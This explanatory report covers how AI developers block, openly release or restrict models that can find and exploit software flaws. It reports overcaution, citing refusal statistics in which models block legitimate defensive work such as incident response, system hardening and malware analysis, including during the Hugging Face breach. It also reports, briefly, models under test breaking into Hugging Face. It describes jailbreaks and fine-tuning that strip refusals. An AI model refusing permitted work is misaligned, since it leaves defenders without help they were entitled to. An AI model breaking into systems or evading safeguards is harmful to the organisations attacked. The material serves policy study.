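# Restricted release, open release or blocking: how AI developers handle models with dangerous cyber capabilities

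## Models that can find and exploit software flaws, and three ways to release them

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have become good at computer security work. They can find flaws in source code and write programs that exploit them to break into computers. People who repair software want that skill, but so do criminals and spies, so a company that trains such a model has to decide who can use it. The company can block the skill for all outside users, offer it to everyone, or limit it to users it selects. In 2026 developers took all three approaches, sometimes with the same model.

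### From a flaw to a patch, and to an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that someone could use to make a system do something its owner does not allow. An exploit is the code or sequence of steps that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can take a lot of work.

Suppose hospitals run a server program that receives scanned documents. The program sets aside 256 bytes of memory for each document's file name, but the programmer forgot to check the name's length. An engineer reading the code notices the missing check and sends a 400-byte name. The extra bytes spill into neighbouring memory and the server crashes. Security people call such a demonstration a proof of concept. It shows that the flaw is real and that an outsider can reach it, but so far anyone using it can only crash the server.

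Taking control of the server is harder than crashing it. An attacker has to learn what sits in memory just past the 256 bytes, then choose the overflowing bytes so that the program jumps to instructions the attacker supplied. Modern operating systems randomize memory addresses to make this harder, so the attacker probably needs another flaw that leaks an address. If the attack succeeds, the server runs the attacker's commands. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, make the same distinction between a proof of concept, which shows that a bug is reachable, and an exploit, which can do harm. They write for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and were most worried about exploits.

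The flaw is called a zero-day while the program's maintainers do not know about it, because they have had zero days to repair it. If the engineer reports it to them privately, they can add a line that rejects long names and publish the corrected version, called a patch. Hospitals that install the patch are safe from this flaw, but those that wait are in more danger than before, because anyone can compare the old code with the new, see the added line and work out what it is for. An attacker who would never have found the flaw unaided can then build an exploit and look for hospitals that have not updated.

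One of those hospitals hires a penetration tester, a specialist it authorises to break in and report how she did it. (A group that does this work is called a red team.) Like the attacker, she compares the two versions, writes an exploit and runs it against the hospital's server. Their work may be identical until they get in. She then writes her report, whereas the attacker encrypts the patient records and demands money.

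Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities is therefore a dual-use capability, meaning it is useful for both defence and attack. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user may be planning to fix the code or to attack somebody who runs it. The request is worded the same in both cases, and the facts that would distinguish them (who is asking, whose code it is, what happens next) are not in the text.

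A similar sequence occurred with a real flaw in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company released only to chosen partners, to scan the operating system OpenBSD. They found a 27-year-old bug that let anyone crash an OpenBSD server by sending it a couple of pieces of data, and they told the maintainers, who issued a fix on 25 March. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) describes searching the public code for the fix out of curiosity, as an attacker could also have done. He found it in a recent line among lines some 25 to 27 years old.

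### What models could do by late 2026

Researchers can measure how well models turn a patch into an exploit. ExploitBench, a test built by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, gives a model a flawed version of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes it. The model has to produce an exploit. The test covers 41 flaws, and the top score on each means running arbitrary code inside the engine, which in a browser is like taking over a whole tab. Cheng and colleagues reported that in May 2026 Mythos Preview reached the top score on 21 of the 41 flaws, and the only other model to reach it did so on two. They added that the best models in February could barely write exploits even in simulations with most defences off.

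By September OpenAI was reporting a score of 100% for its own new model, GPT-6 Astra. The company worried that Astra's training data had contained some of the test flaws, so it assembled 20 more recent ones. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that in the process Astra discovered two zero-days in V8 and used them in an attack.

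Those are a developer's figures for its own product. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran a different kind of test and published the results in December. It built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models started on a machine that could reach the network but held no login for it. They had to obtain the secret that unlocks the research division's administrator account, and AISI gave them no guidance beyond that objective. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours at a cost of $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

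The result should be discounted somewhat because several conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, so a member of the public could not have repeated the exercise. No human defenders were watching the network. One Windows protection for login secrets was off for technical reasons, and an unintended router misconfiguration let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that nobody should take the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation today, but he added that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, his advice includes fixing vulnerabilities "within hours, not days". The hospitals in the invented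 case would therefore have to install the patch almost as soon as it was released.

### Hosted models, downloadable weights and safeguards

A developer's options for dealing with this depend on where the model runs. A model consists of its weights, a very large file of numbers produced by training. If the developer keeps the file on its own computers and lets people send requests over the internet, the model is hosted. Every request goes through the developer's computers, so the developer can decline it, record it, close the account it came from, or take the whole model offline.

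A model has open weights when its developer publishes the file that contains them. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download, run and modify the model. The developer cannot see what users ask these copies to do, cut off a user's access or recall the file, because each copy runs independently of the developer.

Developers of hosted models use layers of safeguards to limit what users can obtain. The innermost layer is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on harmful requests until it reliably declines them. Users get around this with jailbreaks, prompts worded so that the model complies anyway. OpenAI reports that, on its own collection of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%. Astra did much better but still failed to refuse about one request in twelve.

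Another safeguard is the classifier, a separate automated system that checks requests and answers for signs of misuse. Some classifiers also check the model's internal activity. A classifier can block an answer that refusal training failed to prevent.

Account monitoring covers a longer period. An observer can learn very little from one question about a memory error, but a good deal from two hundred questions about one hospital's servers. Software and human investigators look for such patterns, and the developer can ban the user. Monitoring can also affect how the model responds. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes training the model to apply a stricter refusal boundary to users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

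All of these layers sometimes hinder honest users, because engineers and attackers send very similar requests. OpenAI warned Astra's users that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security.

Most of these safeguards stop working once the weights are public. Classifiers and account monitoring run on the developer's computers, so they don't cover copies of the model run elsewhere. Refusal training is part of the weights, but anyone who has them can remove the refusals by training the model further on examples they choose (fine-tuning). Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, testers should therefore try fine-tuning a model when they evaluate it if the company plans to release the weights.

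### The three options

The three options are ways of handling a capability, and a developer can treat one capability of a model differently from the rest.

Blocking means denying the capability to all outside users. A developer can withhold the model entirely, which also prevents harmless uses, or release it with safeguards that make it refuse dangerous work. The second option preserves the harmless uses, but the block fails if users can get around the safeguards.

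Open release means making the capability available to anyone without vetting. In the milder form, anyone can open an account and use the model on a hosted service, where the developer can still monitor use and ban users. In the strongest form, the developer publishes the weights, as the Chinese company Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. A model can be openly released while one of its capabilities is blocked, as with a chatbot that anyone can use but that declines to write exploits.

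Restricted release means giving the capability only to users whom the developer has selected or verified. The developer may hand-pick its partners, typically organisations whose software many other people depend on. It may instead offer identity-based access, where anyone may apply and the capabilities a user gets depend on verified identity, stated work and security controls. OpenAI began a pilot of identity-based access, called Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Either way, the developer is trying to give defenders a head start, the time in which they have a capability before attackers can get an equivalent one.

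In 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2, an early text generator, in this way. It feared misuse of the largest version, so it released the model in stages over nine months, starting with the smallest version. In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane gave the name "structured access" to the related idea that developers should let people use a model through a controlled service without giving them a copy.

In practice developers combine the options, and they can treat models in the same family very differently. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) reports OpenAI's test figures for requests involving advanced security work, such as chaining exploits together or getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model on general release, answered 1.5% of them. A version of Sol for approved defenders answered 2%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security work and gave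 only to approved users, answered 95%. Approval by itself therefore did not unlock much of this work, and a defender's level of access mattered a great deal.

### How OpenAI's cyber levels lead to a release decision

OpenAI ties such choices to two levels of capability, High and Critical. It set these levels out of concern about severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

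A model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

Critical also has two conditions, and a model needs to meet only one. The first is that it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them, all without human intervention. The second is that it can devise a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

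OpenAI tests for these levels on a version of the model that rarely refuses, so the rating describes what the model can do before safeguards limit what users can get from it. At High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases the model. At Critical, it must also have them during development, and under the 2025 framework it must halt development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if it announces the change, judges that overall risk does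 not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the other developer.

Within a year, OpenAI went from planning for High models to rating one Critical. In December 2025 it was planning as though each new model could reach High. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* explains that scores on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a contestant breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string, had risen from 27% to 76% in three months. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical for Astra and had paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Later that month, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026)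 reported that the framework itself was under revision. On 1 September OpenAI announced that it rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

OpenAI wrote the thresholds, ran the tests behind the rating and judged the safeguards. AISI's December result is some independent support for the rating, because Astra did roughly what the second Critical condition describes, though only in a simulation with no defenders. The result is weaker evidence about the safeguards, which AISI had turned off.

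Astra went on broad release on 3 September as a hosted model, but at first only a small group of testers could use it for the most advanced security work. Two months later, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI gave the same Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws, and released it only to a small group of vetted customers. The rating requires OpenAI to have strong enough safeguards but lets the company choose among the release options.

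## Blocking: withholding a model or refusing the work for everyone

A developer can block dangerous work for all outside users by withholding the whole model or by releasing it and having it refuse such work. Only refusal requires software that can tell a dangerous request from a harmless one. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, then switched to refusal in June, when it released a model of the same class to everyone but blocked advanced security work.

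### Sorting the requests

Anthropic trained the classifiers for Claude Fable 5, the public model, to distinguish four categories of security request: benign, low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use and prohibited. Requests about the invented hospital server, with its unchecked file names, can illustrate each category.

An engineer who asks for a line of code that rejects long names is fixing a known vulnerability. Anthropic counts this as benign, along with log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart to see how it works, and does not intend the classifiers to block any of it.

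Low-risk dual-use work includes checking which of a hospital's servers are reachable from the internet and finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many requests for such work, but it still blocks a large fraction of them.

Fable's classifiers should block a penetration tester who asks for a working exploit. Exploit development is high-risk dual use, as are guessing or stealing passwords, moving from machine to machine inside a network, and finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find. Anthropic concedes that security professionals do this work every day and that only context separates legitimate use from harmful use. It plans to keep blocking the work on Fable until it can better limit access to people it knows are acting in good faith.

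Anthropic prohibits ransomware, such as a program an attacker would use to encrypt patient records. It also prohibits developing other malware, sabotaging power or medical equipment, tampering with logs and moving stolen data out of a network. Anthropic says these capabilities are far more useful to attackers than to defenders, although it admits that defenders regularly use some of them. OpenAI similarly forbids data exfiltration, malware creation and destructive or unauthorised testing, even for users it has approved for security work.

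Defenders who are blocked from high-risk dual-use work on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models can apply for permission to do it, according to the company's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. Approval does not unlock prohibited work, such as ransomware development or mass data theft.

No classifier can place every request correctly, so Anthropic sets the boundary on the cautious side, accepting some false positives in order to miss fewer attacks. It calls the harmless requests that this catches the "safety margin", and it made the margin larger for Fable than for earlier models. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

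Developers also have to decide what the classifier should look at. Stated purpose is a poor guide, because an attacker can lie about it. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), most of them at the AI security company Irregular, gave three leading models two requests for the same actions, with different introductions. All three models refused one and carried out the other. Their paper, *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, proposes judging the technical content instead. They rate how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm the attack could do and how much expertise the answer supplies. They weigh these against how much the answer helps defenders and how often honest users make such requests.

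One example from Linder and colleagues begins with a request to scan a private codebase for common vulnerabilities, which contributes little to an attack. If the user also asks for an exploit for any vulnerabilities found, the model would be doing the main technical work. If the user then asks it to search the internet for vulnerable targets and run the exploit against them, it would be doing nearly all the work. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can evade this method by dividing the job into small requests that each look minor, so the developer still has to watch what an account does over time.

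### What a blocked user sees

When Fable's classifiers flag a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice each time. Programs that call Fable directly receive a reason for the refusal, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by Willison (2026). In the same statement, Anthropic apologised for not showing users when another set of safeguards, unrelated to cybersecurity, took effect. It had hidden them because visible safeguards take longer to make robust, since people can probe them for weaknesses.

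Other Claude models don't always fall back. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents (models that carry out programming tasks by running commands), recorded the messages that Claude Opus 5 returned. One explained that safety measures had "flagged this message for a cybersecurity topic" and referred to Anthropic's verification programme. A user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, may get only an error message saying that the program cannot respond.

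An agent that works unattended may give no sign that a different model has handled a request. In the *Permission Denied* tests, a flagged Fable request went to Opus 4.8 and the agent carried on with the answer. The frequency depends on the work. Anthropic reports that the fallback occurs in under 5% of Fable sessions overall, but that it occurred in 20.9% of trials on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Someone who administers servers will probably encounter it far more often than someone who drafts contracts.

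### One model with two levels of safeguards

Anthropic launched Fable on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model at the same price, but have different names because their safeguards differ. Anthropic released Fable to everyone. Mythos 5 has the safeguards lifted in some areas, including cybersecurity, and went at first to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers.

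Nachez (2026), in *Same model, different safeguards*, describes the safeguards as a configuration that Anthropic applies when the model runs, separate from the weights. Anthropic can therefore turn this kind of blocking on for one customer and off for another, and can change it without training a new model. After the launch, for example, Anthropic narrowed Fable's biology classifier so that it stopped catching many harmless requests. Refusal training is less flexible because it changes the weights.

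On 2 June, one week before the launch, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it could release Mythos-level capabilities to the public only with highly robust protection against cyber misuse. It said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built such protection, and it called making safeguards "both strong and precise enough" a major challenge. On 9 June it judged its safeguards "now robust enough for a general release".

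Anthropic credits work on the safeguards over the previous few months, including new classifiers that cover a wider range of attacks. It also began keeping 30 days of traffic from all business customers of these models to detect attacks spread over many requests. It acknowledged that the classifiers were stricter than it would like and would sometimes stop harmless work. The public did not get Mythos-level hacking ability, because in Anthropic's tests the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on offensive tasks. Outside testers found Fable's cyber safeguards harder to get around than those of earlier models, though AISI made some progress towards a general bypass in a short first test.

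The fallback also leaves users with whatever Opus 4.8 can do, so it removes only the gap in capability between the two models, and Opus 4.8's own safeguards have to deal with the rest. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. But it is not harmless. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) found that it solved 76% of the exercises in Cybench, a collection of 39 capture-the-flag challenges from hacking competitions, although these are much simpler than a campaign against a defended company.

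### Why a developer might block

Because a block applies to everyone, the developer doesn't have to vet users by examining identity documents or judging whether a small security firm is what it claims to be. Impostors can't get access by deceiving the developer. The block can also be in place on the day of release, before any application process exists.

A developer can also adjust a block on a hosted model, loosening it if it stops too much, and tightening it or taking the model offline if it stops too little. Anthropic withdrew both Fable and Mythos 5 from every user on 12 June because of US export controls, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced their return for 1 July. A developer cannot withdraw a model this way after publishing its weights. When a company is unsure how dangerous a model is, it can block first and still publish the weights later if the block proves unnecessary.

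Linder and colleagues also give a reason to block some requests, though they don't prescribe a particular policy. Defensive value adds up across many people asking fairly ordinary questions, whereas a small fraction of attacks causes most of the harm. If a developer could block only the rare requests that matter to the worst attacks, defenders would lose little. But defenders sometimes need to make those requests too.

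### Why blocking can favour attackers

Writing an exploit is often part of fixing a flaw, as Chris Anley, chief scientist of the security company NCC Group, points out in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026). An apparent vulnerability may be impossible to reach in practice, or may depend on a rare configuration, and an engineer can hardly tell whether it is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. A working attack in a controlled setting also shows whether the patch closes the hole. A model that finds flaws but won't demonstrate them therefore leaves the engineer with unconfirmed findings.

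*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) is named for the time defenders lose when safeguards stop legitimate work. Bianco, who writes for Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, argues that attackers face no such penalty because they can pick a model that doesn't refuse, without needing a jailbreak. He says state-sponsored groups did this after developers banned them from hosted models. Cisco sells security services and has an interest in the problem, but Kassianik and colleagues' results support his claim that such models are available. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, refused none of the Cybench exercises and solved 86% of them, at about $1.45 per solution.

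Policy researchers who want developers to favour defenders call the resulting danger an "offensive overhang". Suppose an attacker uses an unguarded model to find the missing length check in the hospital's server program. The program's maintainers have only a hosted model that is equally capable but refuses such work, so they don't find the flaw. Every organisation that runs the program is then more exposed than it would be if both sides could use the capability.

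This argument depends on attackers having something comparable to the blocked model. If the blocked model is far ahead of everything else, blocking denies its best capabilities to both attackers and defenders, and the overhang is small. The overhang grows as other models catch up. Anthropic's rule for Fable partly allows for this, because Anthropic intends to block only the vulnerability finding that other widely available models cannot do. As those models improve, Fable's users should be allowed to find more vulnerabilities, but the rule makes no such allowance for exploits.

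### How often models refuse defenders

The largest collection of real requests from defenders comes from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems while professionals attack them. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 single-turn conversations from the event, all of them legitimate defensive work. Three models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%.

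The refusal rate depended heavily on the task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (configuring a machine to make it harder to break into), 34.3% of those about malware analysis and none of those about logs. They also refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the others. Campbell and colleagues could predict refusals well from a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning, but hardly at all from such words and claims of authorisation. The models therefore appear to refuse requests that resemble harmful ones, rather than simply matching words against a forbidden list.

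The models refused more often when told that the work was authorised. They refused 21.8% of prompts with a statement such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side) and 11.6% of prompts without one. People who include such statements might be asking for riskier things, so Campbell and colleagues removed the claims of authorisation from the refused prompts. The refusal rate on those tasks fell to 13.7%. Attackers often pretend to have permission, so the models may have learned to treat the claim as a warning sign.

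These figures are probably a poor guide to the exact rates in late 2026. All three models date from 2024, and the refusal count includes vague answers as well as outright denials.

In July 2026, Kassianik and colleagues tested newer models on defensive and offensive tasks. The defensive tasks were 31 questions from a public exercise in which an analyst searches a company's logs to reconstruct how a website was defaced and how a ransomware infection happened. They used Cybench for the offensive tasks. Each model attempted every task three times.

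| Model | Refusals in 117 attack attempts | Refusals in 93 log-investigation attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 2 |

Fable and Sol refused nearly all of the attack work and very little of the investigation. This roughly matches Anthropic's categories, and Fable still earned 88% of the points on the defensive questions. The figures may make OpenAI look somewhat better than it should, because some of the GPT-5.6 runs came from an account that had passed OpenAI's basic identity check. The Cybench refusals also have a drawback, because defenders train on the same exercises.

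Results were less reassuring for finding vulnerabilities, which Anthropic divides between low-risk and high-risk use. *MobileCybench* (2026), a test in which agents look for vulnerabilities and prove them with exploits, found that Anthropic's blocks affected 25.0% of runs with Opus 4.8 and 42.4% with the newer Opus 5. It found no blocks with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol or the open-weight GLM-5.2. The count came from searching transcripts for the exact wording of Claude Code's error message. The Claude figures are therefore reliable, but the search would have missed refusals worded differently, so the zeros are weak evidence that the other models did not refuse.

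Models also differ in how often they refuse to attack the same harmless target. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, asked eight models to attack dummy servers that appeared under the web addresses of real organisations. Refusal rates were 3% for Nvidia's Nemotron Super, 13% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two OpenAI models. The high rates are not clearly errors, because a model that sees a real hospital's address has some reason to stop. By contrast, *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports no lasting refusals in 400 runs of authorised penetration testing on four models. A defender therefore can't predict much from knowing that a model has safeguards, because refusals depend heavily on the provider, the model version and the particular task.

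### When responders hit the safeguards during an attack

Refusals do the most harm during an attack. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI models to reconstruct what had happened from more than 17,000 recorded events. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first used commercial hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained large amounts of real attack code. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

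Log analysis and incident response are on Anthropic's list of benign uses, so by its own standard these blocks were errors. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours, where it says such work would usually take days. Bianco states that the switch delayed the response, but Hugging Face does not say by how long. The company added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to prepare, before an incident, a capable model that they can run themselves. Running the model themselves also keeps stolen passwords and attack data on their own systems.

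OpenCode, an open-source coding platform, had similar trouble during a two-day attack in October, according to 72news.ru's *Нейросети отказались расследовать хакерские атаки из-за систем защиты* (2026), which relays a report by Axios. Leading models helped investigate at first, but began refusing when the responders uploaded possibly malicious code. OpenCode had to get access to a less restricted OpenAI programme before it could continue. By then Anthropic was warning customers to expect such interruptions. According to its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), anyone may use its generally available models to review code or triage alerts, but the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis.

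Some security teams have stopped relying on hosted models for this work. Paolo Stagno, technical director of the vulnerability research company Crowdfense, told InternetUA that his colleagues look for vulnerabilities and write exploits on local systems, partly because an undisclosed flaw can be worth millions of dollars and they don't want it to leave their network. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, thinks refusals are pushing law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open-weight models such as the GLM family. Working with such models is Hugging Face's business, but Bianco doubts that most organisations could make the same switch in the middle of an attack.

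## Open release: publishing the model for anyone to run

Hugging Face could switch to GLM-5.2 during its investigation because the Chinese company Z.ai had published the model's weights a month earlier. Hugging Face did not need to get Z.ai's approval or tell the company about the work. Attackers can use the same weights just as freely, and a developer that regrets publishing a model cannot undo the release.

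### What the developer gives up

Z.ai published a stronger model, GLM-5.3, on Hugging Face in August 2026, and anyone could download it without asking permission. Hugging Face's record for *GLM-5.3* (2026) lists 442,064 downloads. The number of users is probably lower, because one company's servers may download the file many times, but anyone who has the model can also share copies. Existing copies would still work if Z.ai deleted its page.

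Z.ai also can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. If it discovered that GLM-5.3 was unexpectedly good at attacking medical equipment, it could train and publish a safer version, but people who want to carry out such attacks would keep the old one. Ordinary software patches work better because the software's users, such as hospitals, want the flaw fixed as much as its maker does.

Because account monitoring doesn't cover these copies, investigators lose evidence, and the public record of misuse probably undercounts attacks that involve open models.

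Users can also remove the refusals the developer trained into the weights. Z.ai acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### What defenders gain

Some defenders want a model they can run on their own computers, outside its developer's control. A penetration tester's notes on a hospital list ways to break into its systems, so the hospital has good reason not to send them to another company's computers. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* makes the same argument about logs and vulnerability reports that cannot easily leave a firm's own systems.

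With an open model, a tester doesn't have to apply for access, prove who she is or wait for a decision. No provider can refuse her request halfway through a job or withdraw the model. When Anthropic took Fable offline in June, a team that had built its patch checks around the model would have lost it for 19 days. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) mentions an open-source maintainer whose commercial model refused to analyse a flaw in his own project.

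Defenders can also train the model on their own code and past vulnerability reports, or weaken its refusals so that it will write exploits for an authorised test. Hugging Face hosts many open models with their refusals removed, and developers make them mainly for simulated red-team work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Attackers can also download these models.

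Open models are often cheaper as well. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 costs roughly half as much to run as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites results from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models on a broad set of tasks. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, scored 60 at an average of $0.68 per task, while Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34.

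Those prices are for hosted use, and running the model privately takes a lot of hardware. GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion parameters, and the uncompressed file is 1,508 gigabytes. KIberblick lists compressed versions as small as 217 gigabytes, though the smallest loses noticeable quality. A desktop computer costing a little over €10,000 can barely load a mid-sized version, and KIberblick considers the model practical mainly for hosting companies and firms with their own clusters of AI processors.

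A small hospital would therefore probably rent GLM-5.3 from a hosting company. It would keep the low price, but its data would leave the building and the host could cut off its access. If that happened, the hospital could move to a competing host with the same model. A hospital that runs the model itself has to take over the provider's work, which eWeek lists as access controls, logging, monitoring and testing.

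### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 as a hosted model, available through its coding products and API. It held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model and Z.ai strengthened its safeguards. In a statement quoted by the AI news site traeai, the company acknowledged "clear dual-use risks" and described its release as staged. Z.ai also planned to keep the most sensitive exploit functions for vetted partners, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Z.ai could enforce that limit only on its own service, unless it trained the abilities out of the public version.

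The company presented the release as help for defenders. It wrote on X that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces" and also needs "an open shield." ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reported that the company launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for vulnerabilities. Open-source maintainers could request a scan.

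Z.ai also started a public ledger of flaws its models had found in work with Chinese security teams. After expert review and removal of duplicates, the total was 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, some of them about 40 years old.

Reports disagree about the severity of the 1,097 flaws Z.ai singled out. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) describes them as "medium-to-high severity", and My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* agrees. Axios, citing the ledger, says more than 1,000 were critical or high. Maintainers generally treat a critical flaw as an emergency and a medium one as routine, so the two descriptions imply very different levels of danger. The milder description is safer to rely on. Outsiders could check few of the findings at launch, because Z.ai had publicly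 disclosed only 53 and was still notifying the affected projects about the rest.

Security researchers commonly give maintainers 90 days to repair a flaw before disclosing it publicly. Z.ai waited about two weeks before releasing a model that anyone could use to search the same projects, so some of the reported flaws were probably still unrepaired. KIberblick wrote that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved, but that it was notable for a company known for quick releases to delay at all.

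Z.ai released the weights in the last week of August. KIberblick dates the release to the 28th, while noze's *GLM-5.3* gives the 25th, three days ahead of Z.ai's deadline. The licence closely follows the MIT licence, a short, permissive standard text, and lets people use, modify, train and sell the model. The one added condition is that a company that sells access to models and has revenue above $10 billion in any twelve months, counting its affiliates, must pass a security review by Z.ai before using GLM-5.3 commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers.

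This clause affects the largest cloud companies and hardly anyone else. It does not stop criminals, who would ignore a licence. Z.ai also published a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the plain MIT licence, and by 2 September people had downloaded it almost five times as often as the large one.

### What Z.ai's own scores show

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. All the improvement came from post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text. Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, but its model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that cyber capability grew faster than the company expected. The largest gains were in exploitation.

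Anyone who has the published weights can train them further, as Z.ai did with its own model, so the abilities testers measure at release are a minimum. But few outsiders have Z.ai's computing power or collection of training tasks, and most would struggle to match the improvement Z.ai achieved.

The model card compares GLM-5.3 with its predecessor and several competitors, including Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

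| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym tasks solved, longer time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2% | 24.4% | 39 |
| Kimi K3 | 80.0% | 32.2% | 70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% | 130 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% | 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% | 293 |

CyberGym measures whether a model can find and trigger known vulnerabilities in source code, while the other two tests require exploits. GLM-5.3 is therefore about level with the best American models in the table at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them. DeepLearning.AI attributes the Claude scores for CyberGym and ExploitBench to Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable with fewer safeguards. That seems likely for ExploitBench, since Fable's classifiers block exploit development.

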